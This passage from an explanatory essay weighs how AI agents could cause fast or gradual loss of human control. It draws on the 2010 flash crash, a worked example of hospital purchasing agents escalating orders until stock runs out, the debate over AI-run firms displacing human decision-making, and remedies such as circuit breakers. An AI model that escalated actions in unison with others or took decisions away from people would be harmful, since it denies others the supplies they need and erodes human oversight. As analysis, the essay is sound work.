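The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is a well-documented precedent for the fast version. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a US regulator, reports that an investment firm used a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the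 price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few people wanted to buy. The price fell about 3 percent in three minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which cites the official report. It then dropped more than 1 percent in about half a second. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner that the exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price recovered. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

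AI agents could cause the same pattern in markets where no exchange can pause trading. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that buyers' and sellers' agents could destabilize a market by reacting in unison.

Suppose 40 hospitals use AI agents to buy saline, each instructed never to run short. A factory announces a brief delay, and every agent orders two extra days' supply. The surge leads the suppliers' agents to quote longer delivery times. The hospitals' agents treat this as a sign of a worse shortage, and a minute later each places an order 50% larger than its last. If only half the agents react this way, suppliers face half the pressure, and each order is three-quarters the size of the one before.

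| Minutes after the first order | Extra days' supply in each agent's order if all 40 react | If only 20 react |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 115 | 0.1 |

If all 40 react, the fastest agents buy up the stock within minutes and other hospitals get none, although the original delay would have harmed nobody. If only 20 react, the scare dies out by itself. Diffusion could therefore help if the hospitals chose different agents, but not if they all bought the same popular one.

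The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can cause an accident nobody intended, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the trading programs of 2010 followed much simpler rules. An AI agent might recognize a false alarm, or it might find more ways to make one worse.

### Why does hardening do so little here?

Neither story involves a break-in. The importer gave its AI the authority to choose suppliers, and the hospitals gave their agents accounts and budgets. A proof that the ordering software had no flaws would guarantee only that the software carried out the agents' orders correctly. A supplier that checked its customers' identities would find that every order came from a real hospital.

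Limiting what an AI has permission to do would help, as long as its users didn't later loosen the limits. Some preparations for an emergency shutdown would also help, particularly simple backup systems and staff who regularly practice working without AI. These would make it easier for people to take decisions back from AI, if they still wanted to.

### Would wide ownership slow the handover?

Drago and Laine, who favor diffusion, share much of Kulveit and colleagues' worry. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people once they no longer need people's work. Drago and Laine want to harden the world against catastrophes, partly so that governments have no reason to centralize AI. They would then spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic.

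They expect the spread to happen in two stages. At first, AI tools would make people more productive instead of replacing them. A small business could, for example, adapt a cheap model with its local knowledge and keep control of its data. Later, when few people could compete with AI, each person would have AI agents aligned to them. The agents would use that person's judgment and taste to earn them an income. The state would tax this income, so it would still depend on millions of taxpayers, unlike a government funded by oil.

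Critics answer that competition among many owners drives the handover. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies that resist the pressure to lose out to those that don't. They cite Critch and Russell's idea of a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, until they have no commercial reason to protect people.

Suppose companies that let AI make their decisions have 10 percent of a market and grow by 30 percent a year, while the others grow by 5 percent. After ten years, the first group has 48 percent of the market, and after 20 years it has 89 percent, even if no company changes its policy. The result is the same whether ten people or ten million own the shares. A monopoly could keep people in charge without losing customers to a rival, though nothing would force it to.

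The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since ownership affects who receives the income and competition affects who makes the decisions. A million small owners might all have a decent income, yet each would earn less by overruling their AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and suggests that this problem could begin in that first stage. If those teams win while their human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values even with a person involved in all of it.

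Owning property may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues mention Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Still, people with their own income can more easily demand rules that bind every competitor. Drago and Laine propose one that would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as executives or board members. This would keep a person formally in charge, although that person could sign whatever the AI recommended. They admit that making people more productive won't work forever, and mainly hope to gain time. Wide ownership would probably slow the loss of income and political influence, but it would do much less to slow the handover of decisions to AI, and the extra competition might speed up that handover.

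### Circuit breakers and other remedies

Gruetzemacher classifies both the slow and fast versions as accidental loss of control, and recommends automatic circuit breakers, which cut a connection when something moves too fast. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. For AI, a company could limit how many decisions an agent makes in a minute, and a government could prepare to separate parts of a network. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

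Suppose the hospitals' agents needed a person's approval to order more than five extra days' supply at once. The first three orders would go through, and the fourth, for 6.8 days, would wait for approval. But in a real shortage, the limit would delay a hospital that urgently needed more. Reid and colleagues recommend similar limits on how often agents act, what they spend and which tools they use, but they acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to set.

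False alarms matter more as the response becomes more drastic. A breaker that checks conditions every minute and trips wrongly once in 100,000 checks will cause about five false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each one pauses trading for five seconds, but not if it cuts power to a whole country. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe shutdowns.

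Someone also needs the authority to install such safeguards. After the flash crash, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange that paused trading, urged regulators to require similar pauses across all stock markets. Reid and colleagues point out that an organization can limit all its own agents, and a shared marketplace can set rules for its members, but nobody governs agents that meet on the open internet. Those agents increasingly use tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite research by Britain's AI Security Institute on one common type of server that offers tools to agents. It found that the share of tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 to 62 percent in a year.

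Circuit breakers suit the saline story much better than the coffee story, in which nothing moves fast enough to trip one. For the slow version, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of the economy goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue to support human work. People could also have AI delegates that argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

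The companies that sell AI agents could make both kinds of accident less likely. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 indicators of how a company affects society's ability to cope with failures of AI agents. The indicators include how much the company lets agents do without approval, whether it can halt them quickly, and whether it repairs the harm they cause.

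Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered safety best where it helps to sell products, for example in verifying agents' identities and testing what they can do. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money: fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues write that the documents omit rapid intervention, but their table lists automated containment and checks that can stop a risky action. Microsoft therefore seems to have some ways to stop an agent but no public commitment to an emergency shutdown.

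The documents also describe a progression from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", so Microsoft is promoting part of the handover that worries Kulveit and colleagues. This evidence covers only what one company chose to publish. Simons and colleagues picked Microsoft partly because it publishes unusually detailed material on AI governance, and they expect companies with similar incentives to have similar gaps.
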